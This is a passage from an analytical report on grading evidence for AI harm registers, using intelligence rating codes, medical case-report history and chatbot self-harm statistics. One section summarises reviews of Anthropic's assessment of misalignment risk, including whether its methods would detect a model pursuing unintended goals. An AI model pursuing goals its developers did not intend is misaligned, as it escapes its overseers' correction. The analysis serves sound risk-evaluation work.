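| D | Is not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
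| E | Has a history of false information | 5 | Improbable: illogical and at odds with other information |
| F | Has too little history to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects the report itself. pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* gives the example of B2, the rating for a report that comes from a source with a strong record and fits what else is known, but has no independent confirmation.

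F and 6 mean that there is no basis for judging the source or the claim, so they don't rank below E and 5. Someone who contacts an incident tracker for the first time has no record and should be graded F. Grading them E would imply that they had misled people before.

Analysts grade the source and the claim separately because a reliable source can pass on a false claim. A careful newspaper may accurately quote a doctor who is mistaken, and a habitual liar may hand over a genuine chat log. A single grade would have to average the two, making the newspaper's story look too strong and the chat log too weak. Wikipedia's *Admiralty code* explains that analysts should consider each scale in isolation, so that a source's reputation does not settle whether its latest claim is true.

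### Do analysts keep the two grades apart?

Early tests suggest that people mostly do not grade the source (the letter) and the claim (the number) independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that most reports graded by US Army personnel during a field exercise received matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. Samet (1975) asked Army intelligence officers how likely reports with various combinations of grades were to be true. Their answers depended more on the number than on the letter, and different officers gave quite different probabilities for the same grade.

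Some overlap between the two grades is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to provide true information. To prove that matching grades are a mistake, someone would have to know which reports were true and show that the letter affected the choice of number more than it should have. But if nearly every B report gets a 2, the number adds almost nothing to what readers learn from the letter.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, criticise the code itself. Terms such as "usually reliable" have no agreed numerical meaning. Giving a source a single letter also implies that its reliability is fixed, although a source may know a lot about one subject and little about another. The code provides no rule for deciding whether a B4 report deserves more weight than a D2 report. Because the number depends on how well a claim fits existing information,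 a true report can receive a poor rating if it contradicts what analysts already believe.

This last problem would be serious for AI trackers, which are partly meant to discover new kinds of harm. The first report of a new harm has no other information to corroborate it, so an assessor who found it surprising might give it a 4 just because it is new. A tracker could avoid this by reserving 4 and 5 for claims with positive evidence against them and giving 6 to claims that nobody has been able to check.

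Trackers could also give a source a separate letter for each subject. A technology reporter with an excellent record on data leaks may have no record on psychiatric causation. For a claim about psychiatric causation, the assessor should rate that reporter F or instead grade the psychiatrist whom the reporter quotes.

### Directive 203

The Admiralty code grades individual reports. For conclusions that draw on many reports, US agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. It requires analysts to choose from seven bands of likelihood, each with a percentage range. The UK has a similar "probability yardstick", also with seven bands.

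| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

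The American bands meet at their edges, while the British ones have gaps between them. The gaps discourage arguments over whether a 21% chance belongs in one band or the next, but they leave an analyst who estimates 22% without a term. Definitions also differ between fields. "Likely" means 55–80% under the directive and 66–100% in an IPCC report, which is another reason for a risk register to print the numbers.

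Directive 203 treats an analyst's confidence in a judgement separately from how likely the event is. Confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts usually call it low, moderate or high, but the directive doesn't define those levels. The National Intelligence University found that analysts mainly consider the quality of their sources when they choose a level. Some also consider how many assumptions they had to make, how hard the question is and whether somebody may be trying to deceive them.

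Analysts rate a judgement's likelihood separately from their confidence in it because a probable judgement can rest on thin evidence, which makes it easy to overturn. If an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 60% after reading two news reports, a single new document might move the estimate to 30% or 90%. The same document would hardly change the estimate of a colleague who reached 60% after studying the country's army for years.

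Directive 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They may not write "we have low confidence that a coup is likely", which some readers would take to mean that a coup is unlikely. Instead, they would write "A coup is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on two news reports." The National Intelligence University records that senior officials were confused when both appeared in one sentence. The climate experts whom Kause and colleagues surveyed had similar trouble.

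Other parts of the directive would suit a risk register well. Analysts must distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and say whether a judgement has changed since they last published one. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change it.

The standard has been stable. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, on the US government's intelligence website, the Director of National Intelligence reapproved the 2015 version in June 2023, and the page lists no later revision. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives shows 2025 amendments to several others but none to this one, though it also omits the 2023 approval. But *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece from Tulsi Gabbard's time as director, argued that her wider reforms were a chance to rethink how analysts express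 probability.

### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

In January 2025 the CIA said "with low confidence" that a research-related origin for COVID-19 was "more likely than a natural origin". Its statement, quoted in Edwards (2025), *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, But Confidence Remains Low*, added that both remained plausible.

The likelihood part of this statement means a probability above 50%, if those are the only two possibilities, but the CIA could have meant 51% or 75%. The confidence part describes the evidence, and low confidence suggests that it is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" (Fortune, 2025). Under Directive 203, analysts are supposed to avoid putting both in one sentence, as the CIA did here. The directive covers analytic products rather than a spokesperson's remarks, but most of the public saw only the remarks.

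News organisations differed in how they reported the CIA's judgement and its confidence level. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* kept the low confidence in its full headline, though "most likely" sounds stronger than "more likely". The Daily Mail's headline, "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", dropped the confidence level and presented a comparison of probabilities as fact. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, rated this a misrepresentation because the CIA had not reached that conclusion.

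Using two sentences instead of one would probably not have prevented this, since an editor can quote the first and ignore the second. A percentage range might have helped more, because a headline like "CIA sees 55% chance of lab leak" is duller but hard to mistake for certainty.

CBS News reported that the judgement was also not a response to new intelligence. The CIA had completed it at the request of the Biden administration, and John Ratcliffe ordered its release two days after becoming the agency's director. Other agencies had disagreed over much the same evidence. In 2023, four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. When evidence is this weak, analysts' background assumptions can determine which explanation they consider more likely.

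We may never learn who was right, because China has not cooperated. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies use: whether the work met professional standards, whether it was accurate and whether it helped a decision-maker. He concludes that none is perfect. Agencies can't apply the accuracy test to a question like this one, so they can only check how carefully analysts reached the answer. The accuracy test will also be unavailable for many claims about whether an AI system caused a particular injury.

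### Words or numbers

Directive 203 attaches numbers to its words, but analysts still publish the words. The dispute over this practice goes back at least to Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

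Ordinary phrases are just as vague today. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* lists the probabilities people attach to some of them. "A real possibility" can mean anything from 22% to 89%, and "it could happen" from 2% to 56%. The consequences of this vagueness can be serious. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair" chance. General Gray, the officer responsible, had meant odds of roughly three to one against. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites an account in which Gray still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

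Fixed bands, like those of Directive 203, remove most of this ambiguity but still discard information. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to match various sets of probability terms, then compared their accuracy with that of the originals. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even when it followed the terms that US analysts are told to use, so the lost detail was informative.

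A small calculation shows where the loss comes from. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose events that a forecaster rates at 79% do happen 79% of the time. The average score is

0.79 × (1 − 0.79)² + 0.21 × (0 − 0.79)² ≈ 0.166

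If an editor replaces 79% with "likely" and readers read that as the middle of its band, 67.5%, the score rises to about 0.179, which is 8% worse. The score for a 70% forecast would barely worsen, because 70% is already near the middle.

For rare disasters, the Brier score understates how much rounding matters. Probabilities of 1% and 5% both count as "almost no chance", and the score barely distinguishes them. But if the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at 1% and 500 at 5%. A register of AI hazards will contain many such entries, and using a single term for all of them would hide which ones deserve the most money.

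People who prefer words to numbers make three main arguments. A figure such as 63% can suggest a calculation when the analyst only had an impression. Readers may then act more boldly than the evidence justifies. Having to choose a number may also harm the analyst's judgement.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested such objections in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to the objection that numbers make readers bolder, participants who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. The objection about analysts had more support, because participants who had to estimate probabilities numerically became more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. Training might correct this,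 but a small tracker with volunteer editors may not be able to provide it.

The forecasting evidence is also less relevant to some AI claims than to others. Tournament questions have clear answers by a set date, so participants can learn from their mistakes. A register should give a number for similar questions, such as "will a court find a chatbot provider liable for a death by the end of 2027?" But there may never be a clear answer to whether a chatbot contributed to a death last year, and forecasters who get no feedback may not be accurate enough to justify an exact number. For such claims, a probability range with a verbal label is a sensible compromise, as long as the register states its confidence separately.

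### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a published example of likelihood and confidence differing. It assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and rated the risk as low. The report breaks its argument into claims with labels such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". "Somewhat unlikely" is not a Directive 203 term, so outsiders can't use the directive to translate it.

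METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

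These views are consistent because the reviewers attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards or alignment training. A model that couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan would be fairly safe even if it were misaligned, but this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. If a register recorded only "low risk", readers couldn't distinguish this judgement from one based on years of reassuring tests.

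Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. Under the Admiralty code, METR might therefore deserve a good letter for reliability as a judge of the argument. But the facts it judged came from a company with an interest in the result, and METR's involvement does not independently confirm them.

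METR had better access for its second review, in November, which covered the risk that AI systems might automate AI research and development. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for this *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The claim about the threshold would need its own rating.

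Confidence can also change while the risk rating stays the same, and a register with a single column for the rating would not record that change. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less confidence. Its best tests had become too easy for its models and could no longer show how capable the newest ones were.

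### Grading the invented file, report by report

An analyst applying the Admiralty code to the invented file would grade each item once for each of two claims, because an item may support one better than the other. The first claim is that a person discussed self-harm with a chatbot and later harmed themselves. The second is that the chatbot contributed to the self-harm.

| Item | Chats and self-harm occurred | Chatbot contributed |
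|---|---|---|
| Story by a reliable newspaper whose reporter read the logs and medical records | B2 | F3 |
| Lawsuit that paraphrases the chats | F3 | F6 |
| Story that only repeats a lawsuit | F3, as for the lawsuit | F6, as for the lawsuit |
| Settlement without admission | No grade | No grade |
| Provider's usage statistic | No grade | No grade |

The newspaper drops from B to F in the second column because its record on ordinary facts doesn't show that it can judge psychiatric causation. The claim still gets a 3 if the logs contain encouragement to self-harm. The families who sued get an F because they have no record as sources, and the grade is not a judgement of their honesty. A newspaper's statement that a lawsuit exists might be B1, since anyone can check the court file, but that grade doesn't apply to the allegations in the lawsuit. The usage statistic isn't about any of the five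 people. As an estimate of how many users discuss self-harm, it could get C3, because the provider has the data but also a stake in how the figure looks.

Analysts next judge the file as a whole. A climate assessment would leave the confidence field empty here, but Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. They would first have to make the entry more specific, because "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm" could refer to one person or to thousands. The file can best support the narrow claim that a chatbot contributed in at least one of the five cases.

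Suppose the analyst gives each case a 20% chance and treats the five as independent. The probability that the chatbot contributed in at least one is then

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This falls in the "likely" band. But the 20% is a guess. With 10% per case the answer is 41%, or "unlikely", and with 40% it is 92%, or "very likely". The cases are not fully independent either, because a mistaken assumption about how chatbots affect people would distort all five estimates at once. The result depends so heavily on one unsupported number that confidence has to be low. The analyst could write:

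> It is likely (55–80%) that a chatbot contributed to self-harm in at least one of these five cases. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a guess about each case and no independent clinician has reviewed the records. A clinical review that found a more convincing cause in every case would make the judgement much less likely.

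## What a handful of reports can and cannot establish

The approaches disagree most sharply about how much confidence a few unverified reports can justify. Given the invented file, a climate assessor would leave the causal claim ungraded, while an intelligence analyst would call a narrow version of it likely, with low confidence. Medical researchers have argued about the same problem for decades, and some have checked how published suspicions turned out. Their results suggest that a few reports justify different levels of confidence about whether a harm occurred, what caused it and how often it happens.

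### When a single case is decisive

Medical evidence hierarchies put case reports at or near the bottom. Under GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, randomised trials start at "high" certainty and observational studies at "low". Case reports usually drop to "very low" because they have no untreated patients for comparison. Reviewers can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

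GRADE is built for questions about what a treatment does on average. A claim that something happened once is much simpler to establish. One authentic log is enough to show that a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, and a randomised trial would add nothing. The analyst must check that the log is complete and matches the provider's records. If it passes both checks, a single report can justify high confidence that the event occurred.

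Causation is harder to establish, but a single case is sometimes enough. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug reaction that need no further study to confirm the cause. The last column adds a possible AI counterpart for each.

| Decisive evidence | Drug example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The drug makes up the damage | Urinary stones composed mostly of triamterene, a diuretic | False citations in a legal brief that match the lawyer's chat log word for word |
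| The place or pattern of injury points to the drug | Mouth ulcers from aspirin applied there | The same odd error in every letter that one automated system sent |
| Tests reproduce the damage | A skin reaction to the drug plus ultraviolet light, with suitable controls | A car's software repeats its mistake when engineers replay the sensor data |
| The infection matches the product | The same microbe in the patient and in a contaminated batch | Leaked records that match a file in an AI agent's upload log |

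Such evidence would be very hard to explain without the suspected cause, so its likelihood ratio is very large. But a stone containing only a little triamterene doesn't qualify, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming. Aronson and Hauben also accept that researchers need separate data to measure the risk. One stone shows that the drug can form stones, but not how many patients will get them.

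Self-harm fits none of the four types. It has many possible causes, and a person's decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. An unusual method that the chatbot suggested and the person then used would be the closest thing to a fingerprint. It would be strong evidence that the chatbot influenced how the person harmed themselves, but weaker evidence that they would not have done so without the chatbot.

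Coincidence is also a serious possibility when both the product and the harm are common. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 50 million people with that suicide rate used a chatbot that had no effect on it, about 7,000 of them would still die by suicide in a year. Some would probably have talked to the chatbot about their distress, and reporters could easily find five such cases.

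### How often published suspicions proved right

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) followed up 52 first reports of suspected reactions that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Five were planned studies and 47 were anecdotes, many about a single patient. The table sorts the anecdotes by how convincing they were when they appeared.

| Evidence at publication | Reports | Judged correct by 1982 |
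|---|---|---|
| Cause not in doubt, such as an immediate reaction or damage where the drug was applied | 14 | 14 |
| Convincing for another reason, such as a return of symptoms on re-exposure or a known mechanism | 14 | 14 |
| In need of verification | 19 | 7 |

Venning accepted the first 28 anecdotes on the strength of the original reports and looked for later confirmation only where doubt remained. Only the last row therefore tests anecdotes against later evidence, and the success rate there was 37%, compared with about three-quarters (35 of 47) overall. The 12 unconfirmed suspicions were not necessarily false. Eight concerned rare conditions that nobody had since linked to the drug in print. Four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill, for which more anecdotes could not settle the question.

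One of the convincing reports described five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline were so unusual that five coincidences were hard to believe. The invented file also has five cases, but they are far less convincing because self-harm and chatbot use are both common.

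True suspicions can also take years to confirm. One of the 1963 reports linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Researchers verified the link seven years later, but it was not generally accepted until controlled studies supported it 13 years after the first report.

Most suspicions are never examined closely. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, traced 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. By 2003, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Even so, one British drug reference had added 15 of the suspected reactions and another had added seven. Only one addition in each had been confirmed.

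Statistical signals can also go unconfirmed. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up research on 56 signals identified through disproportionality analysis, and found no study that confirmed any of them. One signal was miscarriage after antiviral drugs, for which a later study of patient groups had found no association. The search took place in June 2023, so researchers had had only about two years to study some of the signals.

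Most of the 63 suspicions were never tested, so the three confirmations do not amount to a 5% success rate. A risk register should therefore distinguish "never tested" from "tested and not supported". An old allegation that nobody has studied should keep roughly its initial confidence rating.

Anecdotes have a better record at discovering harm. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, Venning (1983) examined 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal. The review began with reactions already known to be important, so it could not show how many other anecdotal alerts were false alarms.

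Regulators have also acted on anecdotes. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, and case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the products. The share of withdrawals based mainly on case reports fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% after 2000. These figures show what evidence regulators considered enough to act on, which may be less than proof when a drug is dangerous and patients have alternatives.

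### Two case series with opposite endings

In 1990, Teicher, Glod and Cole described six patients who developed intense suicidal thoughts within weeks of starting fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac. All six had depression, which causes suicidal thoughts by itself. The next year, Rothschild and Locke reported on three patients who had attempted suicide while taking the drug and later restarted it. All three became severely restless again and said this restlessness had driven their earlier attempts. The manufacturer's pooled trials showed no increase in suicidal behaviour, and a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not persuaded that the drug was to blame.

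The FDA then pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning. The case reports had identified a real danger but had not shown who faced it. Later analyses found a raised risk in young adults too, but no overall increase in people over 24 and a lower risk in those over 65.

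In the other series, published in the *Lancet* in 1998, Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems. In eight cases, parents or a doctor linked the onset to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Signs of autism often appear at about the age when children receive this vaccine, so in many children the signs will follow vaccination by chance. In 2002 Madsen and colleagues reported that, among more than 500,000 Danish children, those who had received the vaccine had no higher rate of autism.

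The journalist Brian Deer also discovered that a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine makers had been paying Wakefield, and that the lawyer represented some of the children's families. Deer later showed that the paper had misreported the children's histories. The *Lancet* retracted it in 2010, after British vaccination rates had fallen and measles had spread again.

The number of cases and their timing alone could not have shown which series was right. The best early clue about fluoxetine came from patients who restarted it, although they knew what they were taking. For the MMR series, the best warning was how the children had come to the researchers' attention. If a lawyer selects cases because they share a pattern, that pattern is not evidence that the product caused the harm. Registers should therefore record how each case reached its source, particularly when several come from the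 same law firm. A lawyer's involvement is no reason to assume that a family's account is false.

Controlled research on chatbots would need to compare users with similar people who did not use them. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. Heavier users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, but every participant used a chatbot and chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. An experiment of this size also can't measure suicide risk, because at the US suicide rate researchers would have to repeat it about a hundred times to expect a single death. Studies of suicide would need health records from very large populations, though smaller trials could measure suicidal thoughts.

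### Why press reports are poor evidence of frequency

California's self-driving collision filings are a good check on press reports because they don't depend on publicity. Companies must report any collision involving property damage, injury or death within 10 days, according to *AVOID* (2023), a study that assembles data on self-driving incidents. Abraham and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.123 between these filings and the AI Incident Database. Slow reporting doesn't explain the weakness, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to no more than 0.199.

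The phases that they derived from the two series also matched little more often than chance would predict (15.3% of months against 9.7%). Cohen's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, was close to zero:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The exact figures need some caution because the paper reports 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period of only 74 months. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference repeats the kappa without giving a number of months.

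The comparison also puts the database at a slight disadvantage, because it includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. In 46 of the 85 months, the database recorded no incidents, while the official series always had enough collisions to fall into another phase, so the two could not match. They matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months, which is a better rate but still poor.

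Publicity can even make a press-based measure of risk rise while reported collisions fall. Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The company's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press-based measure rose over the same period because journalists were writing about the suspension.

Small differences in visibility can greatly change what a tracker contains. An event has to pass six stages to enter one, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each stage and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. The chatbot reply then has a 53% chance of entering the tracker, compared with 1.6% for the credit score. If both harms happened equally often, the first would still look 34 times as common as the second.

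*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that the OECD monitor's entries on American workers clustered in the arts and entertainment, partly because the Hollywood strikes attracted so much coverage. The monitor classified 70% of the entries about workers in that sector as future threats, compared with 35% of its entries about workers overall. A count of these entries would therefore be weak evidence of which workers AI had already harmed most.

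Comparing one year with another removes some of the bias only if the bias stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots and self-harm, because the lawsuits of 2025 gave reporters a new reason to look for cases.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for harms that nobody counts officially. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period it covers. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the strongest method the data allow.

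| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, as with vehicle crash filings |
| 2 | Combined proxy measures | Several partial sources together support an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No public figures support an estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts cannot agree |

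The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The rule for abstaining resembles the IPCC's rule for withholding a confidence level, but it uses a numerical threshold. For example, the analyst would give no estimate if experts thought that a system had harmed between 100 and 50,000 people. When Mengesha and colleagues applied the framework to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend, partly because attackers don't disclose their failures.

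If the data are good enough, the analyst divides the change in harm by the change in exposure. In the chatbot study, exposure means all conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm means those with an inadequate response. Between 2024 and 2025, harm rose about 1.67-fold and exposure threefold:

1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

Harm per relevant conversation therefore fell to about 56% of its earlier level. The paper has the fraction inverted, as 3/1.7, but its answer is roughly right. Under the framework, such a trend counts as "mitigating", which can be misleading because the total number of harmful conversations still rose.

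The researchers built their estimates from three main inputs. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to all of these users. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

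Most of any error in the number of users or the 0.15% figure cancels out of the trend in safety, because both numbers are used to calculate harm as well as exposure. If only 0.075% of users had relevant conversations in 2024, for example, both totals for that year would halve and the result would still be 0.56. The conclusion that conversations became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

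Those results are weak evidence for a claim about every chatbot, because OpenAI measured its own models. The tests also used "challenging" conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often ordinary conversations went wrong, and the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations may be too high. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable usage figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

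If other companies' chatbots handled 40% of the conversations from August 2025 and had not improved at all, the estimate for 2025 would be about 5.5 million harmful conversations. Harm per conversation would still fall, but by about a quarter rather than the 44% in the original estimate.

The average could also hide a group for whom chatbots became more dangerous. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to character-based chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Character.AI's monthly users rose from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and these platforms separately.

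Their simulation gives a 58.6% chance that the trend was "mitigating", a 9.8% chance that it was "escalating" and a 31.6% chance that it was unclassifiable. These percentages depend on rough guesses about the possible error, a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The simulation also varied harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. The rise in raw database counts doesn't provide independent support either, since part of it comes from OpenAI's own disclosure.

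Medium confidence seems fair for the claim that ChatGPT's responses improved, and low confidence for the same claim about chatbots in general. Neither claim extends to injuries, because none of the evidence measures how often an inadequate response leads to self-harm.

### The invented file, claim by claim

We could be highly confident that any one of the five events in the invented file occurred if authentic logs and medical records support it, even without a verdict. The other four events make little difference to that confidence.

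Causation in each case should stay at "possible" unless the records contain unusually specific evidence. Suppose someone with no history of self-harm began to harm themselves after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot, stopped during an outage of the service and relapsed when it returned. That case would be stronger evidence than all five ordinary ones. It could justify moderate confidence that the chatbot had contributed, though only in that person's case.

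A rater should abstain from estimating frequency, because nothing in the file supports even a rough estimate of how many users the chatbot harmed. The provider's usage statistic supports a Tier 2 estimate, but only of exposure on its own service. If the records are sound, at least five people used a chatbot and then harmed themselves, but the minimum number of people harmed by a chatbot is still zero until somebody establishes causation in at least one case.

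## When several reports are really one

Double-counting means treating the same event or original source as more than one piece of evidence. It can inflate the number of harms in a tracker and the confidence rating in a register.

### How one source becomes many reports

The simplest form of repeated reporting is syndication, in which newspapers reprint a news agency's story, often under new headlines. Similarly, when a family files a lawsuit, dozens of reporters may summarise the complaint without adding evidence. It is harder to notice when two outlets have relied on the same lawyer or former employee, because the articles use different words and may not name the source. A tracker that counts a composite narrative as an event may also double-count cases, because those the narrative describes may already have entries.

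Two reports can share an event, a source, both or neither.

| Two reports | Events | Original sources |
|---|---|---|
| A news agency's story and a newspaper's reprint | 1 | 1 |
| A lawsuit and an article that only summarises it | 1 | 1 |
| Articles by two reporters who interviewed different witnesses to one crash | 1 | 2 |
| Articles about two deaths, both based on one lawyer's account | 2 | 1 |
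| Separate complaints from two users who met the same fault | 2 | 2 |

Working out how many people a chatbot has allegedly harmed requires the number of events, while rating a claim about one of those people requires the number of original sources for that claim.

People tend not to make this correction unprompted. Across the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from a single primary source as when it came from independent ones.

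### What dependence does to a probability

Bayes' rule lets an analyst multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each report in turn, but only if the reports are independent. Suppose the odds of a claim start at 1 to 9, and four independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If all four reports trace to one source, only the first should count, and the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

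Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, the existence of one makes the other no more or less likely. Independent reports can still agree, since accurate reports of one event naturally will. To weigh a second report exactly, we ask how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first report already exists. A newspaper that reprints whatever the agency sends would print a false story as readily as a true one, so its reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose another newspaper phones the hospital first, and would run the story 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Its article has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds from 3:9 to 6:9, or the probability from 25% to 40%.

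Analysts rarely know such percentages. A rough alternative is to estimate how many independent reports the set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is their dependence, from 0 for fully independent reports to 1 for copies. Four reports with r = 0.5 count as 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent reports. The combined likelihood ratio is then 3 to the power of 1.6, or about 5.8, which gives a probability of about 39%.

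| Dependence (r) | Four reports count as | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The formula is a heuristic here. It comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for sampling people in groups, such as households, whose members resemble one another. Survey researchers can estimate r from their data, but someone with four news articles has to guess it. The table shows how much the guess matters.

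Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. But their model concerns sources that give estimates with related errors, like several surveyors measuring one field. The calculation above is exact if those errors follow a normal distribution, every pair is equally correlated and all the estimates agree. A news story is a different kind of evidence because it either appears or doesn't.

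The formula also limits how much reports can add, however many there are. With r = 0.5, even a thousand reports count as slightly less than two, so the probability in the example can never reach 50%. This limit is reasonable for a thousand articles about one lawsuit, but unreasonable if one of the reports is a previously unseen hospital record. Analysts should therefore group reports by source first, and use the formula only for sources whose connection they can't work out.

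### Composite narratives in the chatbot counts

Double-counting and composite narratives badly distorted Mengesha and colleagues' raw counts of chatbot conversations about self-harm. Their software used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harmful conversations each one described, then added up the estimates. For 2025, the estimates for 12 entries totaled 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

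| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 6 |
| Safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies | 3 |
| Composite narratives | 3 |

One composite narrative concerned an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI. The two that inflated the total were based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harms, including self-harm. If these two contributed the round figures of 10,000 and 110,000, the other ten entries contributed only 14 to 25.

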